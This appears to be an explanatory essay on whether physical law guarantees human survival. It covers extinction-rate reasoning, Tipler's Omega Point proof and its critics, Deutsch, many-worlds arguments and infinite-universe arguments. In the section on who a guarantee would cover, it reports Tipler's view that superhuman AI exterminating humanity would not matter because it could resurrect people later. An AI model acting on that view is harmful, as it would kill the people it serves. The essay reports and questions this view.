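# Whether physical law guarantees human survival

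## What a guarantee of survival would mean

Human extinction is the permanent disappearance of human beings, leaving no successors. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) puts the extinct share of all species that have ever existed at over 99 per cent. Physicists, philosophers and risk analysts disagree about whether anything exempts humanity. A few hold that the laws of physics require intelligent life to survive. Many more hold that nothing in nature prevents extinction. Others hold that survival is never assured but is always achievable with enough knowledge. People on different sides often mean different things by "survival" and "guarantee".

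### Extinction and existential catastrophe

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) compares several definitions of the worst outcomes humanity could meet. The simplest equates an existential catastrophe with the extinction of the human species, and she finds two faults in it. First, humanity will end eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the heat death of the universe will leave no usable energy, so only premature extinction is a catastrophe in a sense that bears on anyone's decisions. Second, the biological species does not matter in itself. If human descendants evolved into a different species, or if something equally intelligent and sentient took humanity's place, that need not be a loss. Location is irrelevant too, since people living well on other planets would still be survivors, while unrelated aliens flourishing elsewhere would not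 make up for the loss of everyone here. She amends the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The words "humanity" and "survivors" are best read as including successors.

Even with that amendment, the definition leaves out some outcomes that worry people who study these risks. Greaves gives three examples. A nuclear war or a pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence, from which advanced civilisation never re-emerges. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support, without hastening extinction. In each case people survive, perhaps billions of them, but most of what the future could have held is lost.

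To cover outcomes such as a world dictatorship, a definition of existential catastrophe has to mention value. One could define it as whatever in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future, but people living under a new dictatorship could not be sure that it qualified, because it might yet collapse. Greaves prefers to define it as an event that removes a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. She would accept 90 per cent or 50 per cent as the threshold. This approach takes premature extinction as its benchmark of badness. Some philosophers dispute that choice, for instance because they give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, and Greaves leaves open how they should define the term.

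An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. A law of nature that ensured there would always be people would rule out only the first kind.

### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that humanity is bound to survive can mean that every future the laws of physics allow from the present state contains survivors. This would be a guarantee by law, and the physicist Frank Tipler has argued for one. The claim is extremely strong, because a single permitted future without survivors refutes it, however improbable that future is. It must also specify a period. Anyone who argues that survival is guaranteed forever has to explain away the heat death that Greaves takes for granted, but a guarantee for the next million years doesn't raise that problem.

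The speaker might instead mean a natural bound, a physical, biological or statistical limit that would keep any catastrophe from causing extinction. For example, they might think that no disease could reach every island, or that wars end before they kill everyone. Such a bound could make extinction practically impossible even if the laws of physics permit it.

Or the speaker may mean only that people have good evidence that they are safe. This claim is about what people know, and it can be true even if the other two are false. A driver can have excellent reason to think a bridge will hold today without thinking that bridges are indestructible. Conversely, if physical law guaranteed survival but nobody had discovered this, people would be safe without having good evidence of it.

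People can easily confuse these, usually by treating the evidence as if it were the law. They reason that because humanity has survived everything so far, something must be protecting it.

### Possibility and probability

An event is physically possible if it occurs in at least one course of events that the laws allow. Even extremely unlikely events meet this standard. Greaves points out that even after humanity had died out, a quantum fluctuation (a chance rearrangement of matter that quantum mechanics never excludes) could restore it down to the last atom. By the same reasoning, a fluctuation could presumably remove humanity tomorrow, but neither event is likely enough to count on or worry about.

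Greaves uses the fluctuation to argue against a rival definition, under which an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys the best future still possible. If nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, no event could meet that definition. In her other example, a world dictatorship takes power and will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but its subjects have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it. The best future is still possible, but the takeover is a catastrophe because it has moved nearly all of the probability from good futures to bad ones.

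Refuting the claim that physical law guarantees human survival would show very little about how much danger humanity is in. It would show that extinction is possible, but the probability might be one in three or one in a trillion. Proving the claim would put the probability at zero, though only for someone certain that the proof was sound. Someone who gave the proof an even chance of being right, and who would otherwise put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, should still put it at 5 per cent.

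If the laws of physics are deterministic, then given the exact state of every particle, the chance of human extinction by any given date is already either zero or one. If humanity will in fact survive, the laws guarantee it in a trivial sense, but this would comfort nobody because nobody could work it out. An informative guarantee has to follow from the laws together with facts about the present that someone could know.

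Talk of risk makes sense under determinism for much the same reason. Greaves argues that a fair coin has a one in two chance of landing heads at the level at which people describe coins, whatever its particles are doing. She interprets President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even in the same way. She herself prefers evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a given body of evidence supports a proposition.

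### Extinction rates and evidence

The simplest model of extinction assumes that the danger never changes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues adopt it because studies of how long many groups of organisms lasted suggest that it is a good approximation. Write μ for the extinction rate, the chance of extinction per unit of time. Divide a period of length t into many short steps. The chance of getting through each step is one minus μ times the length of the step, and multiplying all these chances together gives, as the steps shrink, a probability of surviving the whole period of

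e^(−μt)

where e is the constant 2.718...

At an extinction rate of one in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving a century is e^(−0.01), or about 99 per cent. Over 10,000 years it is e^(−1), about 37 per cent, and over 100,000 years it is e^(−10), roughly one in 22,000. Any constant rate above zero eventually brings the chance of survival close to zero, and a smaller rate only delays this. If the rate changes over time, the sum of the rate over the whole period replaces μt in the exponent. A species then has a real chance of lasting indefinitely if its rate falls fast enough for that sum to stay finite, but a guarantee by physical law would require a rate of exactly zero.

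Nobody can observe μ directly, so people infer it, and the standard method is Bayesian updating. One starts with the odds between rival hypotheses, then works out the likelihood of each, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio of the likelihoods gives the new odds.

If a species has an extinction rate of one in 10,000 per year, its probability of lasting 50,000 years is e^(−5), about 0.7 per cent. If the rate is one in a million per year, the probability is e^(−0.05), about 95 per cent, or roughly 141 times as high. Someone who gave the two rates even odds, then learned that the species had lasted 50,000 years, should now favour the lower rate by about 141 to 1. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 for the higher rate should still favour it, by about 7 to 1.

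A third hypothesis is that some law makes human extinction impossible. If it were true, the record of survival would have a probability of 100 per cent, against 95 per cent for the rate of one in a million, so the record hardly distinguishes between the two. A long history of survival can therefore be good evidence that the danger is low but almost no evidence of a guarantee. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply this reasoning to the human record to set an upper limit on natural risk, the risk from processes that human ancestors also faced, such as asteroid impacts. They also test whether the method is biased because only a species that has survived can do the calculation.

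### When no species could vanish

For most of recorded history, educated Europeans believed that species do not disappear for good. The historian Thomas Moynihan, whose book *X-Risk* (2020) describes how people came to abandon this belief, traces it to the principle of plenitude in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*. The principle is that whatever can exist does exist at some time. In stronger versions, everything possible recurs reliably or is already happening. Many who held the principle also believed that the total value in the universe could not change, but the argument about species does not depend on that belief.

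A guarantee of survival needs only a particular notion of possibility, under which anything possible happens at some time. On Moynihan's reading, Aristotle reasoned that if a species could vanish and never return, this would already have happened. Since the world is full of species, he concluded that they must be imperishable. The Roman poet Lucretius expected the world itself to fall apart one day, but still denied that a dying kind could ever have a last member. He thought humanity might be absent for an age but would return.

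Anyone who thinks of possibility in this way cannot say that an event is possible but has never occurred. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, credits the Persian theologian Al-Ghazali, around 1100, with a way of talking about possibilities in terms of logical coherence instead of past experience. Christian theologians later developed the idea because they wanted God to have been free to make a different world. Some even described a world without human minds, though they were confident that God would never create it. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that scholars who have studied this agree that plenitude was dominant until the late Middle Ages and disagree mainly about how much its use varied. His research for the book covered the Western tradition, and he is more tentative about the rest of the world.

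The belief lasted several centuries longer than the logic behind it. Thomas Jefferson, for example, kept changing his reasons for holding it. In *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1787) he listed the mammoth among America's living animals. Monticello's *Species Extinction*, a collection of his remarks on the subject, includes his defence of the entry: nobody could point to a case in which nature had let a kind of animal die out, and the unexplored north and west left plenty of room for mammoths. In a letter of November 1796 he was more careful, writing that because nobody had seen a species annihilated, "the probabilities against such annihilation are stronger than those for it". This was a claim about evidence, and not a foolish one given what he had seen. By 1799 he was making a claim about nature itself. If one link in its chain could be lost, he argued, others might follow until the whole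 system vanished piece by piece. He thought that outcome absurd, so he denied that even one link could be lost.

Georges Cuvier had by then produced evidence to the contrary, in a paper he read in Paris on 4 April 1796, which Martin Rudwick translates in *Georges Cuvier, Fossil Bones, and Geological Catastrophes*. Cuvier used skulls from Ceylon and the Cape of Good Hope to show that Asian and African elephants are separate species, and then that the teeth and jaws of the mammoth match neither. The bones scattered across Siberia therefore came from an extinct animal, not from tropical elephants that a flood or an army had brought north. Together with other unmatched fossils he listed, they seemed to him to prove "a world previous to ours, destroyed by some kind of catastrophe". In the full text of 1799 he added that the beings alive today might one day be destroyed and replaced too.

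Naturalists had long known of fossil shells with no living match, but these had persuaded few of them that species go extinct. Earthguide's *Extinction* explains that an unfamiliar shellfish might live on unseen in the deep ocean, whereas a living mammoth would be hard to miss, and nobody had reported one. The lack of sightings was therefore stronger evidence of extinction for the mammoth. Jefferson suggested that mammoths might survive in unexplored country, but this became less plausible as explorers filled in the map. In his 1803 instructions to Meriwether Lewis, he asked for the remains and accounts of any animals "deemed rare or extinct". Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species by 1800, according to Moynihan. In 1823 Jefferson conceded to John Adams that some kinds of animal had died out, and inferred that a restoring power must exist, because without one everything would eventually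 die out.

Others kept some of the old confidence by supposing that whatever was lost would return. In 1796 the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out that the small probability of a collision with a comet accumulates over long periods, but he expected civilisation to emerge again afterwards. By Moynihan's account, the belief that humanlike beings would inevitably re-evolve was still strong in 1918. Evolutionary theory gave reason to doubt it. In *Thomas Moynihan*, a review of *X-Risk*, Maheshwari singles out Louis Dollo's law of irreversibility, which holds that organisms never return to a former state, even if the exact conditions in which they once thrived recur.

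## The case that physics guarantees survival

Very few scientists have tried to derive a guarantee of survival from the laws of physics. The best-known attempt grew out of *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), by the astronomer John Barrow and the physicist Frank Tipler. The book sets out several principles linking the universe to the observers in it. According to the Weak Anthropic Principle, astronomers can observe only what is compatible with their own existence, so it is unsurprising that the universe is old enough for stars to have made carbon. The much stronger Final Anthropic Principle states that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and, once it has arisen, will never die out.

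The weak principle does not support the final one. It concerns the conditions that had to hold for observers to appear, and those conditions could all end tomorrow. Martin Gardner, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in May 1986, accepted the weak principle as a trivial tautology but thought the final one was not science. He proposed calling it the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle, or CRAP. He read it as relying on the physicist John Wheeler's idea that a universe without conscious observers does not fully exist, so a universe that lost its last observer would no longer fully exist. But someone who accepts Wheeler's idea could still argue that a universe needs observers only at some point in its history to exist fully.

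Barrow and Tipler warn readers in their introduction not to infer what they themselves believe from the book, since cosmologists set out consistent possibilities and use observation to decide among them. They asked what the universe would have to be like if life never died out, and answered that it would apparently have to be closed, meaning finite in size and, in the models they had in mind, bound to recollapse.

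Tipler first took up the question after reading Dyson (1979), *Time without end*, on how life might last forever in an open universe, and he continued with it in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He announces in the book that physics will deliver eternal life, but writes in a later chapter that he does not yet believe the theory himself. The mathematician Frank Birtel, a sympathetic colleague, explains in *Contributions of Tipler's Omega Point Theory* (1995) that the theory's central condition on the end of the universe amounts to assuming that life continues forever. Tipler now agrees. In an interview published as *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (Horgan, 2024), he told the science journalist John Horgan that in 1994 he had merely investigated the consequences of survival, and that he can now prove survival from the laws of physics. The case that physical law guarantees survival therefore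 rests on the later proof.

### Tipler's proof

Tipler's 2001 paper *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography* gives the shortest full version of the argument. It begins with unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that the state of a closed system at one time fixes its state at every other time, past and future. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes slowly radiate away their mass and that this radiation carries no record of what fell in. If so, once a black hole had evaporated completely, nothing would show whether it had formed from a star or from an equal mass of encyclopedias. Two different pasts would have led to the same present, which unitarity forbids.

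Tipler assumes that Hawking's calculation and unitarity are both correct. Since black holes exist, he concludes that the universe must end before any of them finishes evaporating, which would take around 10⁶⁷ years for a black hole with the mass of the Sun. In general relativity, the universe can end before then only by collapsing to a final singularity, a state of unlimited density. Tipler argues that space must then be closed, like the surface of a sphere but with three dimensions instead of two.

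He next asks what the collapse must look like. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on the information I that a sphere of radius R can hold if it contains energy E:

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The answer depends on event horizons, which are boundaries from beyond which no signal will ever reach a given observer. Tipler argues that if the collapsing universe has them, the limit becomes proportional to R², and R shrinks to zero at the singularity. The entropy of the universe, a measure of its microscopic disorder, would then also have to fall to zero. But entropy cannot decrease under the second law of thermodynamics, so he concludes that there can be no event horizons. All parts of the universe must therefore stay in contact with one another until the end, and in the geometry that physicists use to describe such endings,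 all futures then meet in a single point, which Tipler calls the Omega Point.

Left to itself, a closed universe would almost never end in a single point. The starting conditions that lead there make up a zero share of all those possible, just as the exact centre of a dartboard makes up a zero share of its area. The collapse is also chaotic, so small deviations grow rapidly. Tipler cites work on controlling chaotic systems to argue that such a system is likely to reach so special a state only if intelligent beings steer it. Beings in the far future would have to nudge the collapse so that light could circle the universe first in one direction and then in another, infinitely many times. Intelligent life must therefore be present arbitrarily close to the end, because otherwise the known laws could not all hold at all times.

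The universe would end after a finite time, as measured by an ordinary clock. Tipler still counts this as living forever, because the energy released by the collapse would allow an infinite number of thoughts before the last moment.

### Unitarity and purpose

Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, describes unitarity as a form of teleology, or explanation by goals. If an operator U carries the state of the universe from now to some later time, unitarity ensures that an inverse operator U⁻¹ carries the later state back to the present one:

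ψ(later) = U ψ(now), and ψ(now) = U⁻¹ ψ(later)

He infers that a complete account of how the past produces the future is equivalent to one of how the future determines the past, and that survival to the end of time is one of the universe's goals.

The equivalence is sound, but it doesn't single out a particular future. If an asteroid killed everyone next century, the resulting state of the universe would still have exactly one past, and applying U⁻¹ to it would recover the present just as reliably as applying it to a state with survivors. Unitarity would imply a purpose only if a further condition fixed how the universe ends, and Tipler has to derive that condition from black holes and entropy.

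### How information leaves a black hole

At a conference at Windsor Castle, the astronomer Martin Rees objected that he and many other physicists did not accept Hawking's proof that the complete evaporation of a black hole breaks unitarity. Tipler replied that they still had to explain how the information gets out, and that every explanation except his own involved new laws of physics. In his account, no black hole has a true event horizon, so the information emerges during the final collapse.

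Later work has gone against Tipler. Hawking conceded in 2004 that information escapes. In 2019 Geoffrey Penington, and separately Ahmed Almheiri, Netta Engelhardt, Donald Marolf and Henry Maxfield, calculated how the entropy of the radiation changes as a simplified black hole evaporates. They found that it rises and then falls, as it must if the radiation ends up carrying the information, whereas in Hawking's calculation it rises until the black hole is gone. They used ordinary gravity and quantum theory, together with a rule for computing entropy that counts part of the black hole's interior as belonging to the radiation. Physicists still disagree about how the information physically gets into the radiation, and real black holes are more complicated than these models. Still, if black holes can evaporate completely without breaking unitarity, the universe need not end before they evaporate.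 It could expand forever, and the first inference in Tipler's proof would fail.

### Entropy near the end

The cosmologist George Ellis challenged a different part of the proof. In a 1992 preprint, he and David Coule argued that the R² form of Bekenstein's limit applies near the end of any closed universe, with or without event horizons. Information would then fall to zero just when the Omega Point requires it to grow without limit. Replying in *Genesis*, Tipler calculates that this would break the second law once the collapsing universe had heated up to particle energies of about 5 × 10⁴ GeV. That is far below the 10¹⁹ GeV at which physicists expect their present theories of gravity to fail, so he concludes that Ellis and Coule must be using the wrong form.

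This is a reasonable answer to Ellis and Coule, but another revision of the limit poses a more serious problem for the argument. Raphael Bousso reformulated it to restrict the entropy crossing certain converging sheets of light rays, instead of the entropy inside a volume. Tipler (2008) acknowledges in *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model as a Theory of Everything* that Bousso's version does not force entropy to zero near a singularity with horizons, and that Bekenstein has accepted it. Tipler thinks Bekenstein's original version was right, and warns against rewriting a law to avoid a surprising conclusion. But if Bousso is right, a universe could collapse with its horizons intact and its entropy still rising, and nothing would force it towards a single point.

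Tipler can avoid this problem by dropping the entropy argument and assuming from the start that event horizons do not exist, since this alone would solve the puzzle about black holes. The philosopher Graham Oppy, in *Colonising the Galaxies*, objects that the universe seems to contain event horizons, for example around black holes formed by collapsing matter. Tipler has constructed a mathematical model of a universe that appears to contain black holes while it expands but has no event horizons. The model does answer Oppy's objection, because whether an event horizon exists depends on whether some signals will never arrive, which no observation made today can settle. But it shows only that the absence of horizons is consistent with what astronomers see, and a guarantee of survival would require physical law to rule them out.

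### Accelerating expansion

A universe that expands forever has no Omega Point. Shortly before 1999, astronomers studying distant supernovae found that the expansion is speeding up. Oppy noted early that year that, if the consensus of the time was correct, observation had already ruled out Tipler's theory. Tipler agrees that if the acceleration continued forever, intelligent life would eventually die out and his entire theory would be false. His 1994 book predicted a period of acceleration but placed it in the collapsing phase, a choice he described to Horgan as the worst mistake of his life.

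Tipler's remedy is for life to stop the acceleration. He attributes the acceleration to the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass and which, he argues, cannot settle into its lowest-energy state while the universe contains more matter than antimatter. He predicts that future beings will learn to annihilate matter, converting all of its mass into energy. Fusing hydrogen into helium, as the Sun does, converts only 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass. Using up the matter would let the Higgs field settle, which would cancel the acceleration and bring on the collapse that these beings need.

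Nobody has found a way to do this, but Tipler expects it to happen because, he argues, the laws of physics would otherwise fail. One civilisation could not do it alone, because matter has to disappear everywhere and the universe's accelerating expansion prevents anyone from travelling more than about 10 billion light years. Tipler concludes that other intelligent species must exist, roughly one to each region of that size. In the same paper he cites the biologist Francisco Ayala's estimate that the chance of an intelligent species evolving on an Earthlike planet that already has single-celled life is below 10 to the power of minus one million. Tipler needs this to happen many times across the universe, and his only reason for expecting it assumes the ending he set out to prove.

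Recent measurements have made a collapse somewhat easier to imagine. The simplest explanation of the universe's accelerating expansion is a cosmological constant, a form of dark energy whose density never changes and which would keep the expansion going forever. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team, which maps galaxies from Arizona, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. When they combined their map with data on the afterglow of the Big Bang and on supernovae, the results favoured a changing dark energy over a constant one by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the set of supernovae. Physicists conventionally require five to claim a discovery. The 4.2 figure relied on supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey, and a recalibration of that data in late 2025 reduced it to 3.2.

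Even if the weakening is real, the universe may not collapse. Dark energy could fade towards zero and leave the universe expanding more gently forever. For a collapse, its density would have to become negative, or something else would have to reverse the expansion. Some models allow this. Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye, in *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), fitted one to the new data and found that the universe would recollapse about 33 billion years after the Big Bang, or some 20 billion years from now. If they are right, the collapse Tipler needs would happen without anyone having to annihilate matter. Life would still have to steer it, and an unsteered collapse would kill everyone.

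### From conflicting laws to survivors

Even if Tipler had shown that quantum mechanics, general relativity and the second law cannot all hold unless life survives, it would follow only that either life survives or one of these laws fails somewhere. He picks survival because experiments have confirmed the laws so well. But nobody has tested them in a universe collapsing to a point, and physicists already expect general relativity to break down there.

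Tipler himself offers Einstein's work of 1905 as a model of reasoning from consistency. Einstein saw that Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism conflicted with Newton's mechanics, although experiments had supported both. He kept Maxwell's equations and replaced Newton's, which turned out to be an approximation that works at low speeds. He did not infer that events would arrange themselves to keep both theories true. By that precedent, a conflict among today's laws at the end of the universe would be a reason to look for the law that needs replacing.

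The last inference, from the improbability of the Omega Point to the presence of life, has a similar weakness. Even if a universe needed intelligent steering to reach the Omega Point, it would follow only that an Omega Point requires survivors, not that one will occur. Tipler needs the earlier steps to establish that it will occur, and anyone who doubts them has no reason to expect the steering either. Oppy adds that a state with a zero share of the possibilities can still come about. A dart lands on some exact point, although each point had a probability of zero. So the universe might conceivably reach an Omega Point with nobody steering.

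It is also unclear whether anyone could survive long enough to steer. In a 1994 review in *Nature*, which Oppy quotes, Ellis called Tipler's book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". On physical grounds, he objected mainly that the rising temperature would break up molecules, then atoms, then nuclei, and leave nothing that could reliably store or process information. Tipler answers that life will no longer consist of atoms by then. He told Horgan that superhuman artificial intelligences are necessary in the far future because human bodies could not exist in so small a universe. This avoids the objection only if fields and particles can compute under those conditions, and no established theory of quantum gravity shows that they can.

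Tipler insists that the theory is testable, and he used money from the investor Peter Thiel to build an apparatus that looks for an unusual property of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. He reports seeing the predicted signal every time. A positive result would be evidence about his account of the early universe, but hardly any evidence about whether life survives. Oppy similarly objects that the predictions in the 1994 book, such as the masses of the top quark and the Higgs boson, could all be right in a universe with no Omega Point.

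### David Deutsch's version

The physicist David Deutsch thought that Tipler's exaggerated claims had led most scientists to reject a good idea. In *The Ends of the Universe*, a chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch (1997) argues for the Omega Point without relying on black holes or entropy. He starts from what he calls the Turing principle, that it is physically possible to build a universal computer, one able to simulate any physically possible environment to any desired accuracy. Such a computer needs unlimited memory and an unlimited number of steps, but in most models of the universe it would run out of energy or time. Deutsch argues that, under plausible assumptions, only a universe ending in an Omega Point allows infinitely many steps, so the actual universe must end in one. He concludes that intelligence will survive to the end, because somebody would have to steer the universe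 there and keep inventing better ways to do so.

Deutsch anticipates the complaint that this stretches a principle from finite machines on Earth to infinite ones at the end of time. He replies that every scientific theory goes beyond the finite number of cases that confirm it, and that a principle of approximate universality would explain nothing. But such a principle could be true even if it explained little. Every computer people have built would work just as it does now if the universe allowed only an enormous but finite number of computational steps. Deutsch also wrote that the theory deserved to prevail until someone refuted it, experimentally or otherwise. Astronomers discovered the following year that the universe's expansion is accelerating.

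The survivors in his chapter must keep finding ways to increase their memory and speed before each deadline, and if they fail even once, "the sky will fall in on them and they will die". This danger is hard to reconcile with a guarantee of survival. If the Turing principle ensures that they will always succeed, they are in no danger, but if they can fail, the laws of physics permit a future without survivors.

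### Who the guarantee would cover

Even if Tipler and Deutsch were right, humanity could still die out. Deutsch says that people can decline to steer the universe, and that if they do and the Turing principle is true, someone else will steer it, presumably an extraterrestrial intelligence. Tipler agrees in a reply he inserted into the chapter, writing that, if necessary, another intelligent species will evolve elsewhere "to replace us when we falter". Unrelated aliens are not survivors in Greaves's sense, so nuclear war, engineered disease and asteroids would be no less dangerous.

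Even if the survivors do descend from people, Tipler does not expect them to be human. He writes in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* that in the far future our descendants "won't be Homo sapiens", whether they are silicon machines or organisms with DNA. This matters less, because successors count as survivors. But he is also relaxed about losing people in the meantime. In *The Physics of Immortality*, he writes that, apart from the deaths of the individuals, the death of the species is an evil only "for a limited value system". When Horgan asked about artificial intelligence, Tipler said that superhuman systems could exterminate humanity if they wished, but that this did not worry him because they would know they could resurrect everyone later. Oppy doubts that a computer simulation of a dead person would be that person. Anyone who shares this doubt should regard extermination followed by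 simulation as extinction.

### Survival in some branch

Deutsch was unsure whether his principle requires an Omega Point in every universe or only in some. He accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. Under that interpretation, humanity escapes any danger in at least one branch, provided quantum events could lead to its escape. This guarantee is much weaker, but it doesn't require an Omega Point.

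A related argument, known as quantum immortality, concerns individuals. In a 1998 paper, the physicist Max Tegmark imagined an experimenter facing a gun that fires or stays silent depending on a quantum measurement, with even chances each round. On the conventional view, the experimenter has one chance in 1,024 of surviving ten rounds. If every outcome occurs, the experimenter is certain to be alive in some branch after ten rounds, or after a thousand, and is not alive in the other branches to notice that the gun fired. Some people have concluded that one should expect, from one's own point of view, never to die. Under Tegmark's strict conditions, however, the shot must be almost certain to kill, and must do so before the experimenter can notice. Most deaths meet neither condition, because people usually decline through many stages in which they are still conscious.

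The philosopher David Lewis took the reasoning seriously and found it frightening. In *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, published in 2004 after his death, he argued that people who believe in many worlds should leave out the branches in which they die when forming expectations, since they will have no experiences there. They should still give full weight to the branches in which they are injured, so they should expect to survive one danger after another while the damage accumulates. Lewis thought this was a good reason to hope that the many-worlds interpretation is false.

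Lewis's rule about expectations is controversial. Critics say that a branch in which one dies is a real part of one's future, and that ignoring it replaces the question of what will happen with the question of what one will be around to see. Even those who accept the rule cannot extend it to humanity, because it tells each person to set aside only the branches without that person in them. The remaining branches include those in which other people die, and in most of the branches where a person survives a war that kills nearly everyone, nearly everyone else is dead.

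The many-worlds interpretation does not make human survival more likely. Each branch has a weight, and the weights follow the same rule as ordinary quantum probabilities. If humanity's extinction rate is one in 10,000 per year, the branches that still contain people after 100,000 years have a combined weight of about one in 22,000, the same chance of survival that someone who rejects many worlds would calculate. The branches where everyone has died are equally real and have nearly all the weight. The claim that some branch contains survivors is therefore the principle of plenitude applied to branches, and it adds nothing to the claim that survival is possible.

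Once branches have separated, they no longer affect one another in any way that matters, so people in a branch where a war never started cannot rescue people in a branch where it did. People's actions now still make a difference because they change the weights of the branches. If dismantling a weapon cuts the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, then on the many-worlds view it cuts the total weight of the branches that end in extinction by the same amount.

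### Survival in an infinite universe

An infinitely large universe would also contain survivors somewhere, whichever interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. The argument appears in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (2006), by the philosopher Joshua Knobe and the physicists Ken Olum and Alexander Vilenkin. Inflation is the theory that the early universe briefly expanded extremely fast. In many versions of the theory, the expansion always continues somewhere and produces new regions without end. Under quantum mechanics, a region of finite size can have only a finite number of distinguishable histories over a finite time. With infinitely many regions, every history that has some chance of occurring therefore occurs infinitely often.

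A region the size of the visible universe has a finite number of possible states, which Tipler puts at up to 10 to the power of 10¹²³, using Bekenstein's limit and an estimate by the physicist Roger Penrose. An exact copy of the Earth would typically be extremely far away. But if the premises hold, there are infinitely many Earths with the same past as this one, and on some of them people avoid every catastrophe for the next million years. The premises are open to dispute because astronomers can see only a finite part of the universe and have no direct evidence that the rest is infinite or that inflation continues.

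If the premises are true, the people on those other Earths are survivors of a kind. They are closer to us than Tipler's aliens because they have the same history and memories up to the present. But they are not our successors, because if everyone on this Earth died, no child, language or library would pass from it to any of the others.

For every Earth that avoids catastrophe there are others, identical to it today, that don't, so not knowing which one we are on is little reason for comfort. If the chance of extinction this century is one in ten, then humans will die out on about one in ten Earths in any large and representative sample, and someone who can't tell these Earths apart should put their own risk at one in ten. That proportion doesn't depend on how many Earths there are. Similarly, if one lottery ticket in a thousand wins, selling more tickets makes it more certain that somebody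 will win but doesn't improve the odds of any ticket already sold.

The argument also does not show that anyone survives forever. Tipler's 1992 paper *The ultimate fate of life in universes which undergo inflation* argued that life cannot continue forever in any of the standard inflationary models, because its complexity has an upper limit, and once life reaches that limit it must either die out or start repeating itself. A simpler problem is that under any constant extinction rate, the chance of surviving a finite period is above zero, so people would survive past any given date on infinitely many Earths, but the chance of surviving forever is zero however many Earths there are.

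## The case that nothing in physics prevents extinction

One physically possible future without survivors is enough to refute Tipler. The novelist H. G. Wells described several in *The Discovery of the Future*, a lecture he gave at the Royal Institution in London in January 1902. A stray mass might rush in from space, throw the planets about and destroy all life on Earth. A new disease might kill everyone, where earlier plagues had killed 10 or 20 per cent. Wells said that nobody speaking from science alone could declare of such a disease, "That cannot be." He also listed poisonous gas from a comet or from inside the Earth, new predators, and a drug or a madness that wrecks people's minds.

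Astronomers now expect the Earth to overheat, because the Sun is slowly brightening. In *Future trajectories of the Solar System*, Raymond, Kaib and colleagues (2023) expect the Earth to leave the habitable zone, the range of distances at which a planet can keep liquid water on its surface, in about a billion years. Wells thought it practically certain that humanity would end because the Sun would cool until the Earth froze.

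After going through this list, Wells told his audience, "And yet one doesn't believe it." He believed in a purpose in the world and in the greatness of human destiny, and he admitted that he ruled out extinction by an act of faith. His closest thing to evidence was the long ascent from clammy creatures in Carboniferous swamps to human beings, which he expected to continue. Still, he knew which of his beliefs came from science and which came from faith. A century later, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that many people who think they have given up religion no longer notice the difference.

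### A universe with a protector and one without

Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to take the danger of artificial intelligence seriously, devised the thought experiment in *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008) to overcome his own optimism. He had never said that everything would turn out all right, but he found that he had been relying on it. He had once believed that human extinction "was not allowed".

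He begins with the God he believed in as a child. This God did not grant every prayer, just as a loving parent might not do everything a child asks. But no loving parent would let a toddler be run over by a car to teach it self-reliance. He believed that God would likewise step in if something were horrible enough, as the permanent destruction of a mind surely was, so nothing sufficiently awful would ever happen in such a universe.

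If someone tried to escape this protection by simulating a universe on a computer and tormenting the people in it, Yudkowsky answers, God would alter the computer. But God could not change the mathematical fact of what follows from certain starting conditions and rules, any more than he could change the sum of two and two. Those conditions and rules describe a world in which each moment follows from the one before and nobody checks whether the result is acceptable. A conqueror there can murder a million people and live more happily than most, and his victims are saved only if the rules happen to produce a rescue. Yudkowsky suggests that our own world resembles this one.

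His example of such rules is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. Time moves in steps, and at each step:

- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive;
- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive;
- every other cell dies or stays dead.

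In Conway's Game of Life, three live cells in a diagonal line die out in two steps. Each end cell touches only the middle one, so both ends die at the first step. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives. A dead cell needs three live neighbours to come alive, and none has more than two. The middle cell is then alone and dies at the second step, after which the grid stays empty forever. A longer diagonal also loses its two ends at every step, so a line of 101 cells has one live cell after 50 steps and none after 51.

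Suppose the three cells start in a horizontal row instead. The ends die and the middle survives, as before, but this time the dead cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they come alive. The row becomes a column, then a row again at the next step, and alternates this way forever. The same rules apply to the row and the diagonal, and nothing in them depends on whether a pattern deserves to last.

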